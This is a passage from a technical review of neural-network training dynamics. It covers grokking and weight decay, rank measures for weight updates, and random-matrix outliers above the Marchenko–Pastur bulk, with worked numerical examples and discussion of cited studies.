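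In the two-layer networks, the relative distance from initialization and the final test loss depended on α and the initial weight scale σ only through σ²α. This matches the earlier rule for rescaled initial weights, applied to two layers. So on this task, with a fixed architecture and no weight decay, distance was a good measure of how lazy training had been.

The evidence is less clear for the Transformer. It was trained with cross-entropy loss, where α also changes how sharply the loss responds to a given difference between outputs, so varying α does not isolate laziness. In the linearization test, the network's loss diverged early from that of its linearization, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to weight decay, yet the network still grokked later. They conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient to cause the delay but not necessary for it.

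Weight decay and laziness appear to have opposite effects on the delay. With α = 0.5 and a decay coefficient of 1, the Transformer had a long delay. Raising the coefficient to 5 removed it, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

### How weight decay could drive features after the fit

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, something other than classification mistakes must keep its features changing. Pracher and colleagues argue that in many grokking runs, the cause is residual error due to weight decay. Their theory covers homogeneous networks trained on squared error with continuous full-batch gradient descent. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^D. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has D = 2. Weight decay here is an L₂ penalty added to the loss, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to shrinking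 the weights directly.

After the initial fit, the gradient pulls the outputs towards the labels while weight decay shrinks them. For a fixed NTK the two balance at a residual σ (output minus label) of

σ_j = − Dλ / (Λ_j + Dλ) · y_j

along the kernel's j-th eigenvector, where Λ_j is the eigenvalue, y_j is the part of the labels along that eigenvector, and λ is the decay coefficient relative to the scale of the loss. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the network misses 2% of the target in a direction with eigenvalue 1, but 67% in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. The largest relative errors are therefore in the directions that the current features represent worst.

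The gradient that reduces this error also changes the kernel. For a single direction that the task requires, with kernel strength Λ, Pracher and colleagues approximate the change in the one-hidden-layer network as

dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ.

When the output falls short of a positive target, σ is negative, so the first term strengthens the direction as long as a is positive. The second term is the shrinkage from weight decay. Directions needed for the task settle at a positive strength, while the others decay to zero. This argument assumes that a is positive and that one direction can be treated in isolation from the rest.

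When λ is small, the residual σ is proportional to λ, so the growth and shrinkage terms both contain a factor of λ and the kernel changes over a time of order 1/λ. Each gradient step advances time in proportion to the learning rate η, so the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is about 33,000 in the running example. If many held-out examples need a similar kernel strength before their predicted class changes, test accuracy can jump even though Λ grows smoothly.

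Pracher and colleagues looked for the kernel change in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 97. The normalized label kernel developed wave-like patterns, which suit a task whose answers wrap around. The patterns strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and for much of that time training accuracy had already levelled off. This is direct evidence that the kernel changed after the network had fit its training data, but it comes from a single run.

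To test the timing, they trained networks on addition modulo 23 with every combination of 84 learning rates η and 90 decay coefficients λ, for a total of 7,560 runs of 24,000 updates each. When ηλ was small, the networks only memorized. Beyond a boundary, the networks grokked, but with too much decay or too large a learning rate, they failed to fit or lost an earlier fit. At weak decay, the boundary had a slope of −1.17 on logarithmic axes, compared with −1 for an exact inverse relation between η and λ. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% scaled with 1/(ηλ).

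A second grid, of 42 learning rates by 45 decay coefficients, used a one-block Transformer, which is not homogeneous. The boundary was similar, and the networks that grokked typically reached 80% held-out accuracy after about 0.92/(ηλ) updates. Both grids used plain gradient descent with squared error and the same starting seed throughout, so they don't show how well the constant holds for AdamW or other initializations.

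The grids are much better evidence for the timing than for the growth of the kernel. Pracher and colleagues did not measure Λ in these runs. They inferred its starting value (0.92818) and its threshold (0.92849) from the shape of the boundary. Taken literally, these values would mean that Λ grew by only 0.03% before the network generalized, and the fit also needs a correction factor of about 25 in the crossing time. They caution that the fit does not show how much the kernel grew.

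They also tried to shorten the delay by changing the kernel early. They trained 40 pairs of networks with matched data and initial weights. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its label kernel towards that of an already trained network. With the penalty, the average time to 50% held-out accuracy fell from 20,200 updates to about 13,500. So the state of the kernel early in training affects when the network generalizes. But a better kernel would also help a model that kept its features fixed from then on, so the speed-up doesn't show that ordinary networks improve their kernels in the same way.

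### The same delay with fixed features

Models that cannot learn features also grok. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to copy another linear model on random Gaussian inputs, without weight decay in the basic case. The training loss gives little weight to directions that are rare in the training sample. The test loss gives equal weight to all of them, so it falls later. If r is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, the delay is approximately

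log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

At the learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. The test accuracy rises sharply only because a prediction counts as correct once its error falls below a threshold. The loss declines smoothly past that point.

Weight decay produces the 1/(ηλ) delay in fixed-feature models too. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that ridge regression (linear regression with an L₂ penalty) can fit its training data early but generalize well only later, and that weakening the decay can make this delay arbitrarily long. When there are more weights than examples, some directions in weight space don't affect the training predictions. Only weight decay acts along these directions, and it multiplies the random initial values by 1 − ηλ at each step. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives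 this slow decay exactly for linear models and finds that the delay scales the same way in modular addition.

A small example shows how this affects the distance from initialization. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, the correct output is always zero, and the features are equally strong in every direction. Fitting the data quickly removes the initial weights in 100 directions, which brings the relative distance to 32% and leaves the test error at 90% of its initial value. After 1/(ηλ) steps, weight decay has shrunk the weights in the other 900 directions by 63%, the distance has risen to 68%, and the test error has dropped to 12%. The distance grows and generalization improves long after the model fits the training data, even though the features have not changed.

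This is not limited to linear models. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove for a broad class of losses that training with very weak weight decay first follows the path it would take without decay. At a time of order 1/λ, it then drifts towards smaller weights while still fitting the data. The theorem by itself doesn't imply a lower test error, but they show an example in which the test loss falls as the weights shrink, and they support the mechanism with experiments on several synthetic regression tasks. They also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The quadratic task of Kumar and colleagues appears to be a counterexample, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes another model in which the delay persists without decay.

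Pracher and colleagues accept that the 1/(ηλ) timing cannot distinguish feature learning from a slow change with fixed features. But they point out that a fixed-feature model has a constant NTK, whereas they observed the normalized kernel of a real network reorganize after it had fit the training data. This is a good argument for the network they measured, but it doesn't extend to the thousands of runs in the grids, where they recorded only accuracy.

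Movement of the NTK is an imperfect marker of when the features changed. Pracher and colleagues describe an image-classification study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which the NTK moved substantially before the delayed improvement in test accuracy, while the geometry of the hidden representations changed closer to the improvement. They also cite a 2024 study of parity (deciding whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd), in which the leading patterns of the NTK became predictive of the labels as generalization emerged. The NTK's alignment with the labels may therefore date the change better than its total movement does.

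Test accuracy does not show exactly when the features changed either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* distinguishes when a model fits its training data, when it learns the core feature, and when it reaches a chosen test accuracy. It finds that the model can learn much of the core feature well before it reaches that accuracy. For a run that groks, Δ_C is therefore worth computing between successive checkpoints over the whole plateau, starting from the step at which training accuracy levels off.

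## Which matrix to decompose and which rank to report

Papers that track an update spectrum over training usually decompose one of three matrices: the current weights W_t, the accumulated update ΔW, or a trajectory matrix, whose rows are successive changes in the weights over a short stretch of training. The choice matters because their spectra can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the running example learns a single direction with singular value 4 early in training and keeps it at that strength. Weight decay then halves the initial weights over about 23,000 steps. The stable rank of W_t falls from about 58 to 16 because the random part shrinks while the learned part stays the same. Meanwhile, the stable rank of ΔW rises from 1 to about 16 because ΔW now also contains −W_0/2. The same training run would look like a layer getting simpler in a plot of W_t and like increasingly complicated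 changes in a plot of ΔW.

### The three matrices

The singular values of the current weights W_t describe the whole layer, including whatever remains of its random start. We get them by decomposing the checkpoint without subtracting anything. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, did this for image, speech and language models and found that the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training, and fell further with more weight decay. As the example above shows, the rank can fall long after the layer has learned its feature, so the fall does not show when the layer learned it.

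The spectrum of W_t is also insensitive to small updates. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW cannot change any singular value by more than the spectral norm of ΔW. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly while the effective rank of its weights barely changes. He added Gaussian noise to the language model Qwen3-0.6B, with the noise in each matrix the same size as the real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 59.5% to below 5%. The real update, which produces a working assistant, changed the effective rank by 0.13%.

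Decomposing the accumulated update ΔW shows what training has added or removed since the reference checkpoint. Its spectrum can differ clearly from that of W_t, as Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) found in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their state back through the same matrix at every time step, on three tasks from neuroscience. The final weights were still mostly the full-rank random matrix W_0, but ΔW had only a few large singular values. Keeping W_0 and fewer than ten leading directions of ΔW was enough to bring the loss close to zero. However, shuffling the entries of W_0 while keeping ΔW badly degraded performance unless the initial weights were very weak. Outside that exception, the update depended on the particular W_0 the network started from, so the spectrum of ΔW alone does not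 describe what the network learned.

**The trajectory matrix.** This matrix shows whether the weights have recently been moving in one consistent direction or in several. The computation has four steps:

1. Take m + 1 equally spaced checkpoints and subtract each from the next.
2. Flatten every difference into one long row and stack the m rows into a matrix X.
3. Compute the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, an m by m table of inner products between the rows.
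4. Find the eigenvalues of G and take their square roots, which are the singular values σ_k of X. If u_k is an eigenvector of G, the matching direction in weight space is Xᵀu_k/σ_k.

The Gram matrix makes this practical for large networks. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies the method to all of a network's weights at once, using windows of about ten updates on networks of up to about 10⁸ weights.

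Each direction in the trajectory matrix is a flattened weight matrix, which may have any rank. If weight decay alone moves the weights for ten steps, every step is a multiple of W_0, so the trajectory matrix has one nonzero singular value while the accumulated update has 1024. Conversely, suppose ten steps of equal size have the same input pattern v but perpendicular output patterns. The trajectory matrix then has ten equal singular values, but the accumulated update is the sum of the output patterns times vᵀ, so it has rank one.

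This distinction matters for claims that weight movement is low-rank. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses another trajectory matrix, whose rows are W_t − W_0 at every hundredth step, with the average row subtracted. In runs that grokked, one component held 68–83% of the variance, which Xu describes as rank-one weight evolution. The path through weight space was therefore fairly straight, but this does not determine the rank of the update to any one weight matrix.

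### Choosing the reference and the window

Initialization is the natural reference for measuring the total effect of training, but late in a long run, weight decay and drift can hide a small new feature. Subtracting a checkpoint from shortly before the suspected transition instead removes the earlier changes, along with any part of the feature that had already formed. If the component along a direction grows from 0 to 0.9 before that checkpoint and to 1.0 afterwards, the difference contains only the last 0.1.

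A recent difference can also contain directions the network is losing. Singular values are never negative, so a direction that shrinks by 1 has the same singular value as one that grows by 1. We can tell them apart by computing uᵀWv at both checkpoints, where u and v are the singular vectors of the difference, and checking whether its absolute value has increased.

A sliding reference, such as the previous checkpoint, shows when the weights changed. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same rank measures for the weights and for the differences between consecutive checkpoints of small language models, comparing ordinary training with methods that save memory through low-rank approximations. At 350 million parameters, one such method, GaLore, came close to ordinary training on the effective and stable rank of the weights. On the differences between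 checkpoints, a second method, Fira, came close as well. Conclusions about which methods are alike can therefore depend on the matrix, though with one run per method, the comparison doesn't show how much the values vary by chance.

With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, we can place a jump only within a 1,000-step interval, and we miss anything that appears and disappears between two checkpoints. Combining several checkpoint differences into one window makes the timing even less precise. Ten differences at 100-step spacing cover 1,000 steps, so if we label the window by its first step, a change in the spectrum can seem to come before an event that the window already contains. Labeling each window by its last step avoids this error when testing for an early warning.

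Very short spacing causes a different problem, because momentum makes neighbouring steps similar. In the running example, even if every gradient is independent noise, optimizer steps k apart have a correlation of about 0.9^k. Over ten consecutive steps, the first direction then holds about 73% of the sum of squared singular values, and the first singular value is about 2.2 times the second. Xu treats any ratio above 1.01 as highly significant, but the null model assumes that all directions are equally strong, which is unsuitable for consecutive steps with momentum. If each row covers 100 steps, momentum leaves a correlation of about 5% between neighbouring rows.

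### Five ways to count directions

A rank measure reduces a spectrum to one number. Five are common, and they can disagree widely about the same matrix. Let

p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j²  and  q_i = σ_i / Σσ_j,

so that p_i is the i-th direction's share of the squared Frobenius norm, which many papers call energy, and q_i is its share of the sum of singular values.

In an invented spectrum of 100 singular values, the first two are 6 and 5, and the other 98 are all 0.5. The squares add up to 36 + 25 + 24.5 = 85.5, so the two strong directions hold 71% of the energy.

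| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σ_i that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 66 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i) | 77 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 3.8 |
| Stable rank | Σσ_i² / σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 2.4 |

The first three measures suggest that the matrix uses most of its directions, and the last two that it uses only a few. Both descriptions are accurate because the matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones. Altaf finds the same disagreement between measures in real fine-tuning updates.

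He explains it with a single family of measures,

R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1−α)).

Order α = 0 counts the nonzero directions, order 2 is the participation ratio, and the limit of infinite α is the stable rank. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest directions. R_α never increases with α, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not a finding about the network. The informative comparison is between the update and a random matrix of the same shape, using the same measure for both. For the running example's W_0, the stable rank is 1024/2², or 256.

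The threshold count depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from 1% to 10% of σ₁ reduces the count for the invented spectrum from 100 to 2. Shivagunde and colleagues use an absolute cutoff of 0.1, which makes the count depend on the size of the update as well. With that cutoff, the invented spectrum has a count of 100, but dividing every singular value by ten reduces the count to 2 without changing the spectrum's shape. An update that grows during training while its spectrum keeps the same shape would therefore appear to gain rank.

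The definition of "effective rank" also needs checking. Yunis uses the term for the entropy itself, not its exponential, and then divides the entropy by the number of singular values. The entropy of the invented spectrum is 4.35. If it fell 10%, to 3.91, its exponential would fall from 77 to 50.

Stable rank is the most sensitive of the five measures for detecting a new leading direction, but a growing feature could either raise or lower it. Doubling the first singular value from 6 to 12 lowers stable rank from 2.4 to 1.3, whereas raising the second from 5 to 6 increases it from 2.4 to 2.7. It is better to plot the first several singular values directly, and to use stable rank to summarize the head of the spectrum and entropy effective rank to summarize the tail.

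Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, show why it is useful to report both the effective rank and the singular values. They trained a language model on preferences between responses, using adapters that freeze the base weights and limit each ΔW to rank 64. The effective rank of ΔW fell early, partly recovered and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the leading singular values grew and separated from the rest, though a visible tail of smaller values remained. Someone who looked only at the effective rank might take its recovery to mean that the concentration had reversed.

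### Following one direction through training

A rising σ₁ does not show that the same direction is growing. To check, Yunis compares the singular vectors at step t with those at the final step T:

S_jk = |u_j(t) · u_k(T)| × |v_j(t) · v_k(T)|.

The value is 1 if both the input and output directions agree, and averages about 0.0006 for unrelated directions at width 1024. In his networks, the top singular vectors of the weights settled earlier than the lower ones. The same formula works for ΔW, and applying it to neighbouring checkpoints shows when a direction turned.

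This comparison can fail when two singular values are nearly equal. For example, the singular vectors of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 0.99 lie along the two axes, but adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns them by 22.5°. If the diagonal entries then gradually swap values, the singular values approach to within 0.02 of each other and separate again. By the end, the leading vector lies closer to the second axis than to the first, although a plot of σ₁ would show nothing unusual. Xu describes this as an avoided crossing, in which the curves of the two singular values do not meet but their singular vectors exchange roles.

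The Davis–Kahan theorem gives the general rule. For symmetric matrices, the sine of the angle by which a direction or subspace turns is at most roughly

‖E‖_F / δ,

where E is the change in the matrix and δ is the distance to the nearest eigenvalue outside the group of interest. In the example, ‖E‖_F is 0.014 and δ is 0.02, so the bound for a single vector is about 0.7. Suppose there is also a third singular value of 0.2. For the first two directions taken together, δ is 0.79 and the bound falls to 0.018. The plane they span is therefore stable even though the individual vectors are not.

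When leading singular values are close, we should therefore compare subspaces. If the columns of U and U′ are the top k left singular vectors at two checkpoints, the overlap is

‖UᵀU′‖_F² / k,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/n for random ones, or 1.6% for k = 16 at width 1024. The right singular vectors need the same comparison.

A sensible choice of k puts the cutoff at a large gap in the spectrum. In the invented spectrum, this gap comes after the second value, where the ratio σ₂/σ₃ is 10. The spectral gap that Shivagunde and colleagues report, (σ₁ − σ₂)/σ₁, is only 0.17 here and doesn't detect it, because it compares only the first two values. Searching for the largest ratio between neighbouring values, as Xu does, finds it. The search should exclude very small singular values, since Xu found that ratios between them, such as 0.28/0.14, can otherwise be the largest.

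After choosing a direction from a late checkpoint, we can also measure its strength at every earlier one as uᵀΔW_t v, with u and v fixed. Changes in the order of the singular values do not affect this curve, and its sign shows whether the direction was growing or reversing. A steady rise is weak evidence of a feature. Even if the weights followed a pure random walk, the strength of a direction chosen at the end would grow, on average, in proportion to the number of steps, because we selected it for where the walk finished. A sharp bend is more informative, if the learning rate did not change at the same step.

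## When a learned direction becomes visible above the random bulk

A learned direction can grow for thousands of steps without changing the largest singular value of W_t. The random initial weights already have singular values of every size up to a fixed edge, and a learned direction adds one above that edge only when its strength passes a threshold. Random matrix theory, which describes the singular values of large matrices with random entries, gives formulas for both the edge and the threshold.

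### The bulk of a random matrix

Take an n by m matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values fill a continuous band, the bulk, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the band's shape. In the form used by Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, the edges are

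c(1 ± √(m/n)), with c = s√n.

For a square matrix, the lower edge is 0, the upper edge is 2c, and the density at singular value ν is √(4c² − ν²)/(πc²), whose graph is a quarter ellipse.

The running example has c = 1, so its bulk ends at 2. About 61% of its 1024 singular values are below 1, and only about 14 lie between 1.9 and 2. At this width, chance moves the largest one by no more than about 0.02 in most draws, so a singular value of 2.2 would be a clear outlier. A rectangular matrix also has a gap between 0 and the bottom of its bulk. For example, a 4096 by 1024 matrix with entries of standard deviation 1/64 has a bulk from 0.5 to 1.5.

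### The threshold

Adding a signal θuvᵀ to the square matrix W_0, where u and v are unit vectors unrelated to W_0, gives a matrix that sends v to W_0v + θu. These two terms are nearly perpendicular and the first has length about 1, so their sum has length about √(1 + θ²). For θ = 1.5 this is 1.80, less than the factor of 2 by which W_0 already stretches some inputs. An input that also contains some of W_0ᵀu is stretched more than v, because W_0 sends some of that component to u.

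To find the best input, suppose the new matrix W has a singular value σ outside the bulk, with output vector y and input vector x. Then Wx = σy and Wᵀy = σx. Solving these equations for the components u·y and v·x gives the condition

average of σ/(σ² − ν²) over the bulk = 1/θ.

For the running example the average is (σ − √(σ² − 4))/2. It equals 1 at the edge, σ = 2, and falls as σ increases. The condition therefore has a solution only if θ is above 1, and the solution is

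σ = θ + 1/θ.

Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the leading singular vector and the signal's direction, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them, is 1 − 1/θ² on both the input and output sides. Below the threshold, both overlaps are close to zero. The change at the threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derive the same threshold and location for the eigenvalues of a symmetric random matrix.

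For a square bulk with edge 2c, the threshold is c, the outlier appears at θ + c²/θ, and the squared overlap is 1 − c²/θ². These formulas matter for the choice between W_t and ΔW. Suppose the accumulated update in the running example contains noise of Frobenius norm 8, which gradient noise could produce. The noise entries have standard deviation 1/128, so c is 0.25.

| Signal strength | Matrix | Bulk edge | Threshold | Appears at | Squared overlap |
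|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | W_t | 2 | 1 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | W_t | 2 | 1 | not visible | about 0 |
| 0.5 | ΔW | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

An outlier is always larger than the strength of its signal. In the first row, taking 2.17 as the strength would overestimate it by 44%. Inverting the formula gives the correct strength, θ = (σ + √(σ² − 4c²))/2, which is 1.5 here.

A signal at or below the threshold can't be found from the spectrum alone, but it can still affect the network's outputs. The rank-one update of strength 1, which earlier raised the similarity of two outputs from 0.25 to 0.40, sits exactly at the threshold and leaves the largest singular value of W_t at 2. We can also measure such a signal if we know u and v from an independent source. The random part of W_t contributes only about 1/32 to uᵀW_t v, so a signal of 0.5 would be obvious.

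### Steady growth that looks sudden

If a feature in the running example grows by 0.0001 per step from the start of training, with no weight decay, it crosses the threshold of W_t at step 10,000. If the noise in ΔW has norm 8 throughout, the feature crosses the threshold of ΔW at step 2,500. Its growth rate doesn't change at either step.

| Step | Signal strength | Largest singular value of W_t | Squared overlap with the feature |
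|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 11,000 | 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 15,000 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.75 |

Past the threshold θ = 1, the leading singular value rises slowly at first from the edge of the bulk, because the slope of θ + 1/θ is zero there. The overlap between the leading direction and a known feature rises fastest right at the threshold. A plot of the overlap can therefore make it look as if the feature was learned suddenly, even if it grew at a constant rate.

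The edge can also move. Suppose a feature reaches strength 0.75 early and stays there while weight decay shrinks the initial weights by 0.003% per step. The threshold falls below 0.75 after about 9,600 steps, and an outlier separates from the bulk with no new learning. By the time the initial weights have halved, the edge is at 1 and the outlier at 1.08. The largest singular value falls throughout, so the separation is visible only in a plot that includes the edge. It therefore helps to plot the estimated edge next to the leading singular values for each checkpoint, and to convert outliers to signal strengths before looking for a jump.

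### What one gradient step can produce

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) worked out the transition for the first gradient step of a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are Gaussian, a fixed target function generates the labels, and the output weights stay at their random values during the step. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units N all grow in proportion.

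The step is provably nearly rank one. Its input direction is Xᵀy, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, and its output direction is the vector of output weights. The relative error of this approximation shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The signal strength is proportional to the learning rate, so an outlier appears only if the learning rate is high enough. The rest of the spectrum keeps its initial shape.

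The outlier's direction aligns with the linear part of the target function, but the random matrix W_0 perturbs it, as described above, and the finite sample makes Xᵀy an imperfect estimate of the target direction. With a purely linear target, no label noise and four examples per input dimension, the squared overlap between Xᵀy and the target direction is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. Multiplying this by the factor for W_0 gives the squared overlap between the outlier's singular vector and the target direction, which stays below 0.8 even when the outlier is very strong.

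Ba and colleagues then tested how useful the new features were by refitting the output weights on fresh data with ridge regression. At learning rates just large enough to produce an outlier, the features performed better than random ones but could not beat the best linear function of the raw input. At learning rates larger by a factor of order √N, comparable to those of μP, the features could beat that linear function for certain nonlinear targets.

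This is because the inputs point equally in all directions. As in the earlier comparison of d_F and d₂, a rank-one update with a spectral norm comparable to that of W_0 barely changes the layer's output for such inputs. A network can therefore have an outlier and still be close to lazy training, at least if its inputs have little component along the learned direction. The theory covers a fixed number of steps, and Ba and colleagues found that its prediction for the refitted features can fail when training continues for longer.

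### Spectra of lazy and feature-learning networks

Trained networks show a similar contrast. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same two-layer network from the same initial weights with different optimizers. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units. It was trained on 2,000 examples whose labels depended mainly on a single direction in the input. SGD is gradient descent on small batches. A heavy tail means that many values, instead of a few, lie beyond the original edge.

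| Training | Learning rate | Spectrum afterwards | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearized network | – | – | 0.319 |

The two networks with unchanged spectra did worse than the linearization, and the other two did better. Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate of SGD, training each network until its loss was below 0.00001. An outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and the leading singular vector began to match the target direction better at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the outlier carried the feature in this task.

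However, the bulk alone gives little information about the regime. Wang and colleagues prove that for wide enough networks with fixed output weights, full-batch gradient descent leaves the limiting shape of the bulk unchanged. They point out that this does not rule out outliers and that the network may still leave the lazy regime. A few outliers among a thousand singular values barely change the histogram.

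Thamm and colleagues add a test of the singular vectors. The entries of a random unit vector of length m look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m. For each right singular vector of a weight matrix, the test has three steps:

1. Compare the distribution of the vector's entries with this Gaussian, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
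2. Record the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the vector were random.
3. Average the p-values over about 15 neighbouring singular vectors. Random vectors give an average near 0.5.

They applied the test to fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. The output scale α controlled the regime, and a comparison with the linearized network confirmed which regime each network was in. In the lazy network (α = 5), the spectrum barely changed and the average p-values stayed near 0.5 across the spectrum. With α = 1, the p-values were low only for the largest singular values. In the rich network (α = 0.5), more large singular values appeared, and the p-values were low for both the largest and the smallest singular values. The spacing between neighbouring singular values matched random matrix theory in all three networks, so it doesn't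 help identify the regime.

The test needs only the final weights, so it is useful when the initial checkpoint is missing. But random-looking vectors are weak evidence that nothing was learned. The lazy network still reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% for α = 1 and 52.7% for the rich network, and it fell to 42.3% when the tested layer was reset to its initial weights. Thamm and colleagues say the test misses information partly because ΔW is small relative to W_0. They recommend analysing ΔW, where they found a random bulk plus a low-rank part. They also note that the method fails if the target itself is random. For example, a network that had learned to copy a random-weight network perfectly would still look random.

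### Signals that depend on the initial weights

The formula θ + 1/θ assumes that the signal is unrelated to W_0, which is rarely true in a trained network. In the one-example gradient step −η g hᵀ, the vector g depends on W_0h through the later layers. After a few steps, h also depends on W_0, because the error signal that trained the earlier layers passed backwards through W_0.

This dependence can move the threshold considerably. Suppose the layer learns to respond more strongly to a pattern v without changing the direction of its response. The signal is then θ(W_0v)vᵀ, which has strength about θ because W_0v has length about 1. The classical BBP result for sample covariance matrices then lowers the threshold from 1 to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At θ = 1, where an unrelated signal would just reach the edge of the bulk, this one appears at 2.31. If the layer instead learns to respond less to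 v, no outlier appears in W_t, even if the layer comes to ignore v completely.

In ΔW, by contrast, both changes are rank-one signals of strength |θ|, and the usual threshold applies if the noise is unrelated to the signal.

Lauditi and colleagues provide a general method for such signals. They first calculate how the vectors g and h evolve during training and how they respond to the random weights, then use these quantities to build a matrix whose determinant is zero exactly at the outliers. They call the first training step with an outlier the BBP time. The method works for nonlinear networks of any depth in the limit of infinite width, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of signal terms, and there is one term for each example at each step.

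In a small tanh network with three hidden layers, the calculation closely predicted how the leading values of the hidden weights grew. It usually takes too much computation for realistic tasks, so Lauditi and colleagues checked only the general picture there. They trained convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10 under μP, at widths up to 2048. After thousands of steps, the bulk of singular values in the layer they examined was still in place, and a few values had separated from it. These outliers moved similarly even at width 256, so under μP it seems reasonable to compare networks of different widths by when their outliers appear. In their linear networks, though, the timing and growth of outliers depended strongly on width under the NTK parametrization.

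### Tasks that change the whole bulk

The bulk did not stay fixed on larger tasks. When Lauditi and colleagues trained a ResNet on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many more classes, the bulk of an early layer shifted towards smaller values and a tail grew beyond the bulk's original edge. The change was stronger in six-layer language models of widths 192 to 1536, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. Their final spectra did not fit a constant bulk with a finite number of outliers.

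Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is responsible. A classifier with ten classes can receive about ten independent error signals, which a layer of width 1000 can store in a few directions. A language model of width 768 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can receive signals in every direction its layers have. To test this, they analysed a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width. After a single gradient step, its bulk no longer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law.

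This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited because the calculation covers one step of a linear network, and the image and language tasks differ in much more than the number of outputs. Whatever the cause, the edge of the initial bulk is a poor reference for W_t in such models, since many singular values may lie beyond it and the formula θ + 1/θ no longer converts them into strengths.

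A heavy tail is not a reliable sign of useful features either. In a version of the synthetic task with five target directions, Wang and colleagues found that the heavy-tailed part of an Adam-trained network's spectrum aligned well with those directions. But another of their trained networks had a heavy-tailed weight spectrum and predicted worse than a constant. Some researchers fit a power law to the tail and use its exponent to judge the network. Thamm and colleagues found that a power law did not describe most of the spectra they tested, so the exponent may depend mainly on which part of the tail one fits.

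### Outliers that disappear

An outlier can return to the bulk while the signal that produced it keeps growing. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows this for a linear model that learns a rank-one target from noisy labels. The inputs have singular value 1 in half of the directions and 0.1 in the other half. The model learns each direction at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value, so the weak directions take 100 times as long.

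The target becomes visible early in the strong directions. In the weak directions, fitting the labels exactly divides the label noise by 0.1, making the noise in the weights ten times as large there. The bulk widens as this noise builds up. Depending on the strength of the target, the outlier never appears, appears and stays, or appears and is later absorbed into the bulk. The third outcome requires inputs of sufficiently unequal size. Simulations with 500 by 500 matrices agreed with the theory, including a run in which the outlier appeared and then vanished.

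The part of the weights that comes from the target keeps growing even while the outlier disappears. In the running example, the signal of strength 0.5 is visible in ΔW when the noise has Frobenius norm 8. If the noise norm doubles to 16, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the signal merges with the bulk. An outlier can therefore disappear without the network losing the feature.

The deliberately simple model has no hidden layer. To keep the analysis tractable, Coeurdoux and colleagues study the eigenvalues of the weight matrix plus its transpose instead of the weight matrix's singular values. They report the same sequence of phases for inputs whose sizes follow a power law, which is closer to real data. It is still unknown whether the model explains vanishing outliers in deep networks.

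### Information in the small singular values

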